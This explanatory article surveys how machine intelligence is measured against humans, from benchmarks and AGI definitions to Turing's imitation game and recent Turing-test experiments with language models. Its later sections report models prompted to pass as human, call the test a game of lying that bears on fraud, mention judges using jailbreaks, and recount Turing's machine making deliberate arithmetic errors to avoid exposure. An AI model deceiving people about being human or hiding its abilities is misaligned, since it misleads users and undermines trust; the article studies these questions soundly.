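# Measuring machine intelligence against humans: the Turing test, human-level AGI tiers and tests against paid workers

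## What does it mean to measure a machine against a human?

Most well-known measures of machine intelligence are anthropocentric, meaning they use human behaviour, abilities or work as the standard. The field has used this standard from the start. In 1955 John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College, where they hoped to make machines solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans". Their proposal gave artificial intelligence its name. Nils Nilsson wrote in 1971 that the goal was to build machines for tasks that normally require human intelligence. Both passages appear in a collection of definitions at the University at Buffalo.

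People compare machines with humans in three main ways. In a Turing test, a judge holds a text conversation and tries to tell a machine from a person. Tiered definitions of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with broad abilities at about human level) rank a system by the share of people it outperforms. In economic tests, experts or clients compare a system's work with a paid worker's. These methods can produce different results for the same machine, which is one reason arguments over "human-level" AI are hard to settle. In September 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, suggested that AGI had arrived or was imminent. Musser responded in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that machines had met some older definitions several years earlier and still fell short of others.

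### Turning a word into a procedure

"Intelligence" is an everyday word that does not specify how to measure it. Researchers therefore need an operational definition, which is a procedure that others can carry out and that yields a verdict. For example, the psychologist Edward Tolman, who studied how rats solve problems, defined hunger as the time since the last feeding. He did not deny that hunger is a feeling, but he needed something he could control in an experiment.

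The physicist Percy Bridgman, whose career the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) describes, gave the idea its name and made it famous. He produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him, which broke every known gauge. He had to devise new gauges, and then ask why he could still call what they measured "pressure". In a 1927 book, he worked through the same problem for length. A surveyor can measure a field with a rod, but an astronomer has to time a light signal to the Moon and back to find its distance. Bridgman concluded that different procedures define different concepts, and that strictly each concept should have its own name. In practice, he allowed scientists to keep a single name only if the procedures gave the same numbers wherever both applied.

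In 1923, the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that "intelligence is what the tests test." Boring called this definition narrow and meant it to hold only until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it, though people usually quote it as dogma. The philosopher Donald Gillies later pointed out a problem with treating such a definition as complete. If a test fully defines intelligence, the test cannot be wrong. A football quiz would measure intelligence perfectly as long as its author called it an intelligence test. We can ask whether a test is good only if "intelligence" means more than a score on that test.

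### Benchmarks, baselines and validity

AI researchers usually measure a system with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets them compare systems. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) split a benchmark into a task and a metric, which together stand in for the phenomenon researchers want to measure. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school math word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the right one.

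To compare a machine with people, researchers need a human baseline as well as the machine's benchmark score. A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, experts in the relevant field average about 70% and leading models score 85 to 88%, according to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026). The models are therefore better than these experts at these questions. How far this result generalizes depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is named after.

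A test that is valid for humans may not be valid for machines. McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, gives the example of digit span, the length of the string of digits a person can repeat. Children with a long digit span tend to do well at other intellectual tasks, perhaps because digit span reflects how much information a child can work with at once, so psychologists have good reason to include it in IQ tests. But even an extremely limited computer can repeat long strings of digits, so its perfect score is not evidence of any other intellectual ability.

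In his article, Boring argued that the tests measured something worth naming because people who did well on one test tended to do well on others, as if the tests drew on a "common factor". This correlation was found in people, and Boring saw that it might not hold for animals. A rat that learns a maze has shown a special ability, he argued, but nobody may call the maze a test of intelligence until observation has established the correlation. The same caution applies to machines, probably with more force, since a rat's brain is at least related to ours.

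Exams also make less obvious assumptions about the humans taking them. The setters of AIME, an American mathematics contest that forbids calculators, choose numbers that are easy to handle on paper. Bean and colleagues note that a score on such problems would not predict how well a model calculates with larger numbers.

Researchers often skip these checks. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 that introduced benchmarks for language models. Of these articles, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and 32.4% compared their results with a human baseline. Benchmarks for models that handle images as well as text do somewhat better on baselines. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 of them and found a human baseline for 49, but only one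 of the reports gave the time limit for its human participants. For many benchmarks, then, a claim that a model has reached "human level" is based on no measurement of humans, or on one whose conditions a reader cannot reconstruct.

### Three families of test

Bridgman's rule is a useful way into the tests themselves, because "human-level" has at least three sets of operations behind it.

Tests of indistinguishability check whether a machine can pass for a person. The standard example is the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. The machine has to imitate a human but need not be good at anything else. The judge is usually human too, and the result is how often the judge mistakes the machine for a person or the reverse.

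Tests of rank measure what share of people a machine outperforms. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed nine earlier definitions and case studies of AGI and proposed a series of levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the lowest as "Emerging", for a system equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human, and the highest as "Superhuman", for one that outperforms 100% of humans. Because the levels compare a machine with a whole population, the examiner has to decide which population to use and which abilities to test. The choice of abilities matters because a pocket calculator outperforms everyone at arithmetic, yet nobody considers it a general intelligence.

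Substitution tests measure whether a machine's work is as good as a worker's. OpenAI's charter also compares machines with people at work, defining AGI by the ability to "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Evaluators judge the finished product by whether a client would accept it. A machine doing accounts can pass if the accounts are right, even if it doesn't talk like an accountant or scores below the general public on a test of reasoning.

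A program can be human-level by indistinguishability and nowhere near it by rank or substitution. For example, a program built only to chat like a bored nineteen-year-old might joke, mistype and change the subject whenever anyone asks something hard. Judges who talked to it and to a real nineteen-year-old for five minutes might not be able to tell which was which. But it would score below nearly every adult on a reasoning test, because changing the subject earns no marks, and a firm that gave it a month of invoices to reconcile would get back chat instead of reconciled accounts.

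The families all apply to the bus-stop program but give different results for it, which by Bridgman's standard is enough to show that they measure different things under one name. The results can also differ in the opposite direction, since an intelligent machine could fail the Turing test. McCarthy called the test one-sided because such a machine might not know enough about people to imitate one.

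In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) distinguish human-level intelligence, which means thinking as well as people do, from human-like intelligence, which means thinking in the way people do. Neither implies the other. They cite the Turing test, the DeepMind levels and the OpenAI charter as examples of judging a system only by what it can do, and they criticize such definitions because they give engineers no guidance on what to build. This is a fair criticism of a research plan, but it is less damaging to a measurement, which can be accurate without showing how to build the system it measures.

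### Where the term AGI came from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an unstable arms race. By AGI he meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could do the work of a human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. The machines did not have to resemble brains or be conscious, as long as they could replace human brains in jobs such as running a mine or planning a battle. This makes his definition largely a substitution test. He did not expect AI to stop at human level, and thought it would probably develop in unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence".

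Hardly anyone took up the term from Gubrud. It spread after Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it again without knowing of the earlier paper. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad capabilities, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too controversial and emailed friends for suggestions, and Legg replied with "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates the coinage to 2001, while Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, remembers it as "2002 or so". Goertzel did not love the phrase, but he liked its echo of the "g factor", the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure. He also had a reservation about the word "general", because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

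The definition of AGI in Goertzel and Pennachin's book doesn't mention people. As Burnell and colleagues quote it, AGI meant systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems unknown to them when they were created. This definition requires breadth and the ability to learn but sets no level of performance. Musser reports that many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, AI far better than people across nearly all tasks.

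### Why people became the yardstick

Even if the field had a definition of general intelligence that left humans out, it kept returning to them as the standard, partly for lack of alternatives. In a list of questions and answers he wrote himself, McCarthy asked whether there was a solid definition of intelligence that didn't depend on human intelligence, and answered "Not yet". Researchers could not say in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent, whereas everyone accepts people as an example of broad intelligence, and they are the only such example. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human abilities are themselves far from general, so a standard based on them leaves out most of what an intelligent system could be.

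Human comparisons are also easy to grasp. As Romero and colleagues point out, policymakers and the public have a sense of what people can and cannot do, but not of what a score of 61 on a benchmark means. They mention horsepower as a precedent, since James Watt's unit described the output of engines in terms of an animal that buyers already knew. Watt set a single figure for the horse that later engineers could reuse, but nobody has set a corresponding figure for people, so "human level" depends on the benchmark and on who took the test.

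Comparing machines with people also helps show whether a machine could replace a person. Romero and colleagues call such comparison critical for judging when AI can automate tasks that people now do, and for informing the public about risks. A firm deciding whether to hand over its bookkeeping needs to know how the machine compares with its bookkeeper, and a test without a human comparison cannot show that.

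These reasons do not all support the same test. That machines might replace workers is a reason to compare them with people who do the job, but hardly a reason to test whether they can pass for human in conversation. That we have no other example of broad intelligence is a reason to test a wide range of human abilities. None of the reasons makes human performance the end point. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told Musser, and he and the other early AGI researchers fully expected machines to go past it.

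*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines two opposite mistakes in comparing machines with humans. Anthropomorphic error is crediting a machine with a human trait without good evidence. Anthropocentric error is holding a machine to a human standard without good reason, and so refusing to recognise a real ability because it differs from ours. Researchers can compare machines with humans without making either mistake. Millière and Rathkopf think that research on language models must presumably begin from human abilities, but that researchers should use these as a guide to what to look for and not require every ability to take the human form.

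## What was Turing's test meant to show, and is passing it enough?

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a party game, because he did not want to define "machine" or "think". If the words mean whatever people ordinarily take them to mean, an opinion poll would settle the question, and he thought that absurd.

### The imitation game

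Turing first describes the game without a machine. An interrogator in a separate room questions a man and a woman, known only as X and Y, and has to decide which of them is the man. The man tries to cause a mistake, so if he is asked about the length of his hair, he might describe a woman's haircut. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. She gains nothing by insisting that she is the woman, because the man can say the same. The answers are typed, ideally by teleprinter, so that nobody's voice gives them away.

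In Turing's game, an interrogator tries to tell a man from a woman, and then a machine takes the man's place. The machine succeeds if the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. This criterion compares the machine with people, but Turing gave no figure for how often interrogators go wrong about the man and the woman. Later in his paper, a man plays the woman's part instead. Most later writers drop the man-woman stage and have a judge try to tell a machine from a person.

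The typed channel also draws what Turing called "a fairly sharp line" between physical and intellectual abilities. He saw no reason to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions. Questions can cover almost any other subject, and his samples include a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum. Asked to add 34957 and 70764, the player waits about 30 seconds and answers 105621, but the right answer is 105721. Turing does not comment on the slip. It may well be deliberate, because he says later that a machine built for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose to avoid being exposed by its accuracy.

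Turing also made a forecast, which people often confuse with the criterion. He expected that by about 2000 computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of a correct identification after five minutes, and so would be wrong at least 30% of the time. He did not call this a pass mark. If interrogators mistake the man for the woman in 40% of games, a machine that misleads them in 30% would fulfil the forecast but fall short of the criterion. If they make that mistake in only 20% of games, the same machine would meet both.

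Two years later, Turing described another version of the test in a BBC discussion, quoted in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007). A jury judges many times, sometimes facing a real man instead of the machine, and the machine passes if its pretence is "reasonably convincing". In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) points out that Turing did not want experts on machines in this jury, and concludes that there is no single Turing test, only a number of similar tests. Rapaport also uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between judges who hold a friendly conversation and judges who probe aggressively. Much of the later argument about the test depends on which kind of judge a writer has in mind.

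### Turing's own objection

Turing saw that his game is unfair to machines. A man who pretended to be a machine would fail at once because he is slow and inaccurate at arithmetic, yet nobody would infer that he cannot think. Similarly, a machine might do something that should count as thinking but is "very different from what a man does". Turing called this objection "a very strong one" but replied only that "we need not be troubled by this objection" if somebody can nevertheless build a machine that plays the game satisfactorily.

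How good this reply is depends on what passing the test is supposed to establish. Turing's reply treats passing as a sufficient condition for thinking, meaning that any machine that passes is thinking. Passing doesn't also have to be a necessary condition, one that every thinking thing meets, so once a machine has passed, it doesn't matter that other machines might think in some inhuman way. But the reply doesn't help with a machine that fails, which might be thinking in an inhuman way or not thinking at all.

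This reply may have been enough for Turing's own purpose. He was asking whether any imaginable digital computer could do well in the game, and one success would settle that question even if many machines that think in unfamiliar ways failed. The reply is not enough for anyone who wants to compare machines, because the test does not distinguish between those that fail. The reply also assumes that passing is sufficient, so it cannot be used to show that passing is sufficient.

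### Seagulls and "Flugly"

The psychologist Robert French accepted that anything able to pass the Turing test would be intelligent, but objected that hardly anything except a human could pass it. French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, imagines a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flight but fail, because pebbles can move through the air, balloons can stay up, and penguins can have wings and feathers, all without flying. They settle on a Seagull Test, in which they track a real seagull and an inventor's machine on separate radar screens and certify that the machine can fly if they can never tell which is which. Helicopters, jet aircraft, bats and albatrosses all fail this test.

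The islanders say that failure proves nothing, so their test is not mistaken, but it cannot show whether a helicopter flies. It also gives only a pass or a fail. French thought a good test of intelligence should at least roughly separate a spider from a sparrow and a sparrow from a dog, but all three would fail a test that only a human can pass.

French thought that typed conversation hides much less of what separates a machine from a person than it seems to, which would answer the objection that radar, by contrast, shows a helicopter's differences plainly. He proposed "subcognitive" questions, which reveal the unconscious associations that people build up over a lifetime. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread". Critics might call a reaction-time test unfair, so he also devised questions that look like ordinary conversation. In one kind, people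 rate made-up words, such as how good "Flugly" would be as the surname of a glamorous film actress, or of an accountant in a film with the comedian W. C. Fields.

*Peeking behind the screen* (French, 2000) explains why people find this easy. "Flugly" is a dreadful name for the actress. It suits the accountant because anyone who knows Fields's films can imagine him drawling it. It also suits a child's teddy bear because it reminds people of "cuddly" and the Ugly Duckling. People make these judgments without a learned rule or a dictionary entry for the word.

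One answer would prove little, because people differ. The interrogator first asks a sample of people 50 to 100 such questions and works out the average rating for each. In the test, she puts the same questions to both candidates and picks as human the one whose ratings are closer to the averages. Suppose the sample gives "Flugly" an average of 2 out of 10 for the actress and 8 for the accountant. One candidate answers 1 and 9, a total of 2 points from the averages. The other, who has no feeling for the name, answers 5 and 4, a total of 7 points away. Across a hundred questions, a person's odd tastes should roughly cancel out, while a machine without the associations will keep giving ratings far from the averages.

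French thought that questions could expose even a machine's lack of a human body. If you press your palms together, fold down both middle fingers so that the knuckles touch, and try to part the other fingertips one pair at a time, the ring fingers will not separate. A person can find this out by trying it, but a machine without hands would need a detailed theory of hand muscles. He conceded that intelligent people from other cultures or with unusual bodies would fail the same kind of test. His version therefore compares the machine with the average of whichever group the interrogator questioned, which is a narrower standard than humanity as a whole.

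### Can a machine learn this from text?

French believed that a machine would need to have lived a human life to answer such questions. In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (2001), Turney agreed that the test is too strong but denied that a machine needs a body to give human-like answers. People write about their lives, so their associations should show up in what they write. Turney used the AltaVista search engine, which then covered about 350 million English web pages, to count how often words appeared within ten words of each other. "Flugly" was too rare, so he searched for words beginning with "Flu". He settled on the method before running any query and allowed himself one attempt per question.

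| "Flugly" as a name for | Context words searched | Pages with the context words | Pages that also had a "Flu" word nearby | Rating from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| a glamorous Hollywood actress | actress, glamorous | 12,216 | 1 | 1 |
| an accountant in a W. C. Fields film | accountant, movie | 21,682 | 4 | 2 |
| a child's teddy bear | bear, teddy | 508,833 | 421 | 10 |

Turney calculated the ratings by dividing the fourth column by the third and rescaling the results to run from 1 to 10. Their order matches French's intuitions, but the evidence is thin. Turney checked his ratings only with an informal survey, and the actress's score came from a single page about a milk advertising campaign, where "actress" appeared near the word "Fluid". French's interrogator also compares the ratings themselves, not just their order. If most people think the name suits the accountant, a rating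 of 2 is the sort of answer that would help her identify the machine.

French and Labiouse (2001), in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, tried Turney's method on new questions, and it did badly. When 26 undergraduates rated lawyers as various things, they gave the highest ratings to slimeballs, bastards, dogs and sharks. The program rated slimeballs lowest, just below kangaroos. It also rated "John" the best of twenty names for a father and the best for a mother. Across all twenty names, its ratings for fathers and for mothers had a correlation of 0.99, because "father" and "mother" tend to appear in the same passages and the program had no way to distinguish them.

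These failures are evidence against counting neighbouring words, but weaker evidence against learning from text in general. Today's language models also learn from statistical patterns in text, but they take account of word order and context, and would be unlikely to recommend "John" as a name for a mother. French and Labiouse also argued that the interrogator could try her questions on the program in advance and keep only those it does not answer like a person. This argument does not depend on the program being crude, so it applies to language models too. A fair test would need newly invented words, since "Flugly" has been in print since 1990 and a model may have been trained on French's discussion of it. Turney already worried about this, and checked that the pages behind his smallest counts were not French's own papers.

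An interrogator who has surveyed a population and rehearsed against the machine can exploit any lasting difference between the machine and the average person, even one unrelated to intelligence. This supports French's view that the test is too demanding for passing it to be necessary for intelligence, but only when the judge has prepared this way. Turing's average interrogator, with five minutes to ask questions, would have done no such preparation.

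### A machine that looks up every reply

The case for treating a pass as sufficient starts from how we judge other people. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that a machine would not equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered that by this standard nobody could know that another person thinks either. We go by what people say and do, and follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He imagined questioning the machine about its sonnet as an examiner questions a student, and doubted that Jefferson would still dismiss it if its answers stayed good. Shieber, a computer scientist, compares this view of intelligence to fluency in Italian. Someone who has chatted in perfect Italian for an hour cannot have been faking fluency, whereas a schoolboy can fake an illness by showing the symptoms without having their hidden cause.

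The best-known counterexample comes from the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Block first tries to make the test independent of its judges, who can be too hard on machines with an odd style and too easily fooled by mindless ones. He suggests that intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason, might be the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He then describes a machine that has this capacity but, in his view, no intelligence.

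People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a huge team of programmers who write out every one in which one party's replies are all sensible, and store them on tape. Each time the interrogator types a line, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next line. It can continue like this for an hour on any subject, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who wrote the pun for that conversation.

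Block claims only that some ways of producing sensible replies, such as looking them up, do not count as intelligent. He allows that a machine with its own means of learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, so he does not give programmers the credit for everything machines do. Those means need not be human. If we met Martians who traded with us and contributed to our journals, he would think it chauvinism to deny their intelligence because their minds worked differently. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, contends that the lookup machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

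Block argues that his machine only has to be logically possible, even if nobody could build it. A definition of intelligence gives the meaning of the word, so one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute it. The practical obstacle is the number of possible conversations. Block supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation has about a hundred sentences. That makes 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

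Shieber grants that passing does not logically guarantee intelligence, but he thinks it can still prove something in a slightly weaker sense, which he takes from computer science. In an interactive proof, one party convinces another by answering unpredictable questions, and the chance of error shrinks with every round. Suppose a prover claims that two enormous networks of dots and lines differ in structure, and a verifier cannot check this herself. She secretly picks one network at random, scrambles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks differ, the prover can work out the answer every time. If they have the same structure, the scrambled copy contains no clue, so the prover can only guess and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row.

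Shieber treats conversations in a similar way. A judge draws *k* conversations at random from all possible ones. If a machine can reply sensibly in only half of all possible conversations, its chance of replying sensibly in at least 75% of the sample is below *e*^(−*k*/16), which is about 1 in 500 for a hundred conversations and about 1 in 10^27 for a thousand.

This leaves the lookup machine, which does have the capacity. Shieber's argument against it relies on physics. He assumes that the universe can store at most 10^200 bits, which is a generous limit. English carries about one bit of information per character, so each added character roughly doubles the number of conversations the machine must have on tape. After about 670 characters, or 140 words, the tape no longer fits in the universe. At a normal speaking rate, that takes less than a minute. Even if the limit were 10^1200 bits, a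 conversation of 800 words would exceed it. In a later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), he also counts the time that communication takes, and his blog post *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) puts the time needed at a few seconds.

I would not say that either of them refutes the other, because Block is discussing what "intelligent" means and Shieber is discussing evidence.

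Anyone using the Turing test as a measure can ignore the lookup machine because it is physically impossible, just as a doctor can keep using a blood test even if it would give a false positive for a patient who could not physically exist.

Ruling out the lookup machine does not rule out every other unintelligent program, and Shieber says he has defeated only Block's argument and has not proved that passing is sufficient. Block had already suggested a simpler cheat, which combines a modest store of replies with the tricks of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program Eliza. Eliza imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and turning the user's sentences into questions, and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. A program like this makes up its replies by rule, so it does not need more storage than the universe could hold. A judge who ranges widely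 and unpredictably exposes it. Shieber's calculation assumes such a judge, but a friendly five-minute chat does not provide one. Shieber adds that a transcript proves little to anyone but the judge, because a reader cannot tell whether the judge kept to subjects the machine was ready for.

A stricter judge makes a pass better evidence of intelligence, but also fails more machines for differences unrelated to intelligence. French's interrogator would catch Eliza at once, and would probably catch Block's Martians too.

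### Imitation as a research goal

Some researchers object mainly to what the test encourages people to build, rather than to what it measures. Hayes and Ford (1995), in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, say that passing it is not a sensible goal for AI and that loyalty to Turing's vision had become "actively harmful to our field". *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* blames later readers more than Turing. It says he never meant to define intelligence and always spoke of a "game", though he does write of "our test" in his answer to Jefferson. The paper is right about the practical problem, which is that the test is all or nothing, so a team that has got halfway learns little from failing.

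The sum in Turing's own example shows how trying to pass the test can lead engineers astray. A team that wants to pass has to make its machine slower at addition and teach it to make plausible mistakes, just as an inventor on French's island would have to make a flying machine dip in the air like a seagull. None of this improves the arithmetic or the flying. The test is also flawed as a measure, because past a certain point a machine that improves will do worse on it. Building on his own argument, French (2012) recommends in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* that computers be built to interact with people instead of imitating them.

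## Have machines passed the Turing test, and what did the judges go by?

Language models have passed a Turing test in which ordinary people question a machine and a person by text for five or fifteen minutes. Machines still fail some other versions, so whether they have passed *the* Turing test depends on which version a writer means. Rapaport noted in January 2026 that some people still believe language models have not passed.

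*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that machines have passed. Cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen posted their first results in March 2025 and added a longer test for the journal version of May 2026. They note that interrogators in earlier three-party tests identified older language models as machines more than 90% of the time.

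### The three-party experiment

Each interrogator chatted on a split screen with two "witnesses", knowing that one was a person and the other an AI system. Both tried to convince the interrogator that they were human. After at most five minutes, the interrogator chose which one was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. The software briefly delayed the AI's replies so that instant answers would not give it away.

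The participants were 126 undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Each played four rounds as interrogator and four as human witness. Jones and Bergen preregistered the experiment, putting their hypotheses on record before collecting the data. They analysed 1,023 games, and the median game had only eight messages.

Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5, at the time one of OpenAI's leading models, and LLaMa-3.1-405B, an openly available model from Meta, each with two prompts. The plain prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. It also described the game and some recent news. The persona prompt added an instruction to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included an older OpenAI model,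 GPT-4o, with the plain prompt, and Eliza, the chatbot from the 1960s.

A system's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator chose it over the real person.

| AI witness | Students | Online participants | Both groups |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
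| Eliza | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

### Passing by failing to find a difference

A model passed if its win rate was not significantly below 50%, the rate that guessing would give. A pass therefore means that the experiment failed to find a difference, which is more likely when interrogators are careless. If everyone had clicked at random, every machine would have scored about 50% and passed. As a check, the experiment included Eliza, and interrogators chose the person over it in 77% of games, so most of them were paying attention and could tell a weak machine from a person.

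This check shows that the interrogators could detect a large difference, but they might have missed a small one. Among the students, LLaMa with a persona won 49 of 108 games (45%), but with so few games the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 55%. Among the online participants, even the two models with the plain prompt met the criterion, in about 70 games each. The students could tell both from humans, and Jones and Bergen conclude that the models did not robustly pass without the persona.

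GPT-4.5 with a persona won significantly more than half of its games in both groups, so its result doesn't depend on a failure to find a difference. This is odd in a test of indistinguishability, because an interrogator who reversed every verdict would have identified GPT-4.5 correctly 73% of the time. Its conversations must have differed from the human ones in some way that people noticed and misread. Jones and Bergen reply that two real people would not always split the verdicts evenly either, since some people seem more human than others. That seems a fair answer if the question is whether a machine can pass for a person, but it means a 73% win rate is not evidence that GPT-4.5 talks the way people do.

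The results also show that Turing's forecast of 30% wrong verdicts was easy to reach. Both newer models reached it with the plain prompt, and Eliza came close, with 27% among the online participants.

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment with fifteen-minute games. It had 205 online participants and 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. They replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn the older model. With the same persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa 56%, while Eliza fell to 17%. Both models passed, though GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was only marginally significant. The extra ten minutes seem to have helped judges identify Eliza but not the language models.

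### How much of the result is the prompt?

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, from 36% to 73%. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than Eliza in either group. One could therefore credit the pass to the people who wrote the prompt, since the model only followed their instructions.

Jones and Bergen disagree, arguing that every program needs instructions of some kind and that a language model with no prompt would fail for the trivial reason that it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. They accept that the models could not easily infer what would make them seem human. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a UC San Diego press release about the experiments, Bergen distinguishes appearing human from working out how to do so, and suggests that the models were less able to work it out.

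*Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) describes a Turing test run in Finnish in May 2026. The researchers asked ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own prompt, and it wrote instructions to play an ordinary Finn who types quickly on a phone, forgets details, sometimes dodges questions and never writes lists. They added only a rule that each answer should be about as long as the human's. Of the 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 mistook the machine for the human and 3 were undecided. The researchers had predicted that the model would fail, because it would have seen much less Finnish than English in training.

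The Finnish result is a pass by the study's preregistered criterion, but 36 games are too few to rule out much. The study's measure subtracts wrong verdicts from right ones and divides by the total, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges scored 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.30 to 0.36. If nobody were undecided, a score of 0.36 would mean that judges were right 68% of the time. Jones and Bergen's interrogators could tell GPT-4.5 with the plain prompt from a person, and they were right 64% of the time. The Finnish result is therefore compatible with either a pass or a clear failure. Matching the length of the answers also removed a clue that judges might have used.

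### What the judges went by

Turing imagined interrogators asking for sonnets, sums and chess moves, but Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk. They did so in 61% of games, with questions such as what the witness had done that day or what their job was. In half the games they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, and in 19% they asked whether the witness was human. A game could fall into more than one of these categories.

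Interrogators' reasons for their verdicts also had little to do with intelligence. The most common concerned the witness's style (27%), such as a typo or a more "human" choice of words, followed by how the conversation flowed (23%). Many people reported only a gut feeling. Those who chose Eliza as the human sometimes said it was sarcastic, or too rude to be an AI.

Judges based some of their most accurate verdicts on a witness not knowing something that any AI should know. To seem human, a language model therefore has to hide much of what it knows, as Turing's machine had to hide its skill at arithmetic.

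Asking about human experiences was among the least effective strategies, perhaps because the models' training text contains so much about falling in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions. Few people tried either, and Jones and Bergen could not tell whether these strategies worked or whether skilful interrogators happened to use them. Knowing more about language models or using chatbots more often did not consistently help.

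In Finland, judges were wrong more often than right when they went by language. Sixteen judges treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer in 23 verdicts, and only 2 of those verdicts were correct. Judges did better when they looked for signs of a personal history or probed the known weaknesses of language models. Segersven and Henttonen point out that language had been the most reliable clue in similar games between people, because outsiders who tried to pass as members of a group gave themselves away by how they spoke.

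### From intelligence to humanlikeness

Bergen concludes that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". In 1950, a lack of intelligence was the most obvious sign that something was a machine, so testing whether a machine seemed human also tested its intelligence. Now that machines answer many questions faster and more accurately than people, intelligence is no longer enough to make them seem human and can even make them seem less so. The win rates support this reading, because GPT-4.5 scored level with a 1960s chatbot when its prompt lacked a paragraph about slang, which should not happen in a test of intelligence.

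Jones and Bergen add that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person, or how badly it fits their idea of an AI, and so measures humanlikeness only indirectly. This explains how a machine can outscore real people. It also implies that the same machine could score differently in a few years, once people expect AI systems to use slang and make typos.

They argue that superficial tricks alone could not have won the models half of the games, because in the three-party test a machine has to seem more human than the actual person it is up against. This argument is weaker than it looks, because if interrogators decide mainly on style, the real person is also competing on style and can lose.

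Their case for keeping the test is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on intelligence. They describe the test as a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a system can take a person's place in a conversation without the other party noticing. It also directly measures deception, since a machine wins only by making someone believe something false. Jones told UC San Diego that for the models the test is "a game about lying". Both abilities matter for fraud and for jobs that consist of short exchanges with strangers. The interrogators knew that one witness was a machine and were trying to catch it. People chatting online usually aren't warned, so a model that passes here would probably deceive people more easily in ordinary life. These experiments did not test whether it could then talk them out of their money.

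### Did the judges miss something?

Judges can fail to tell a machine from a person because the two write alike or because the judges overlook differences. A pass doesn't show which reason applies. One way to find out is to give the same text to a different judge.

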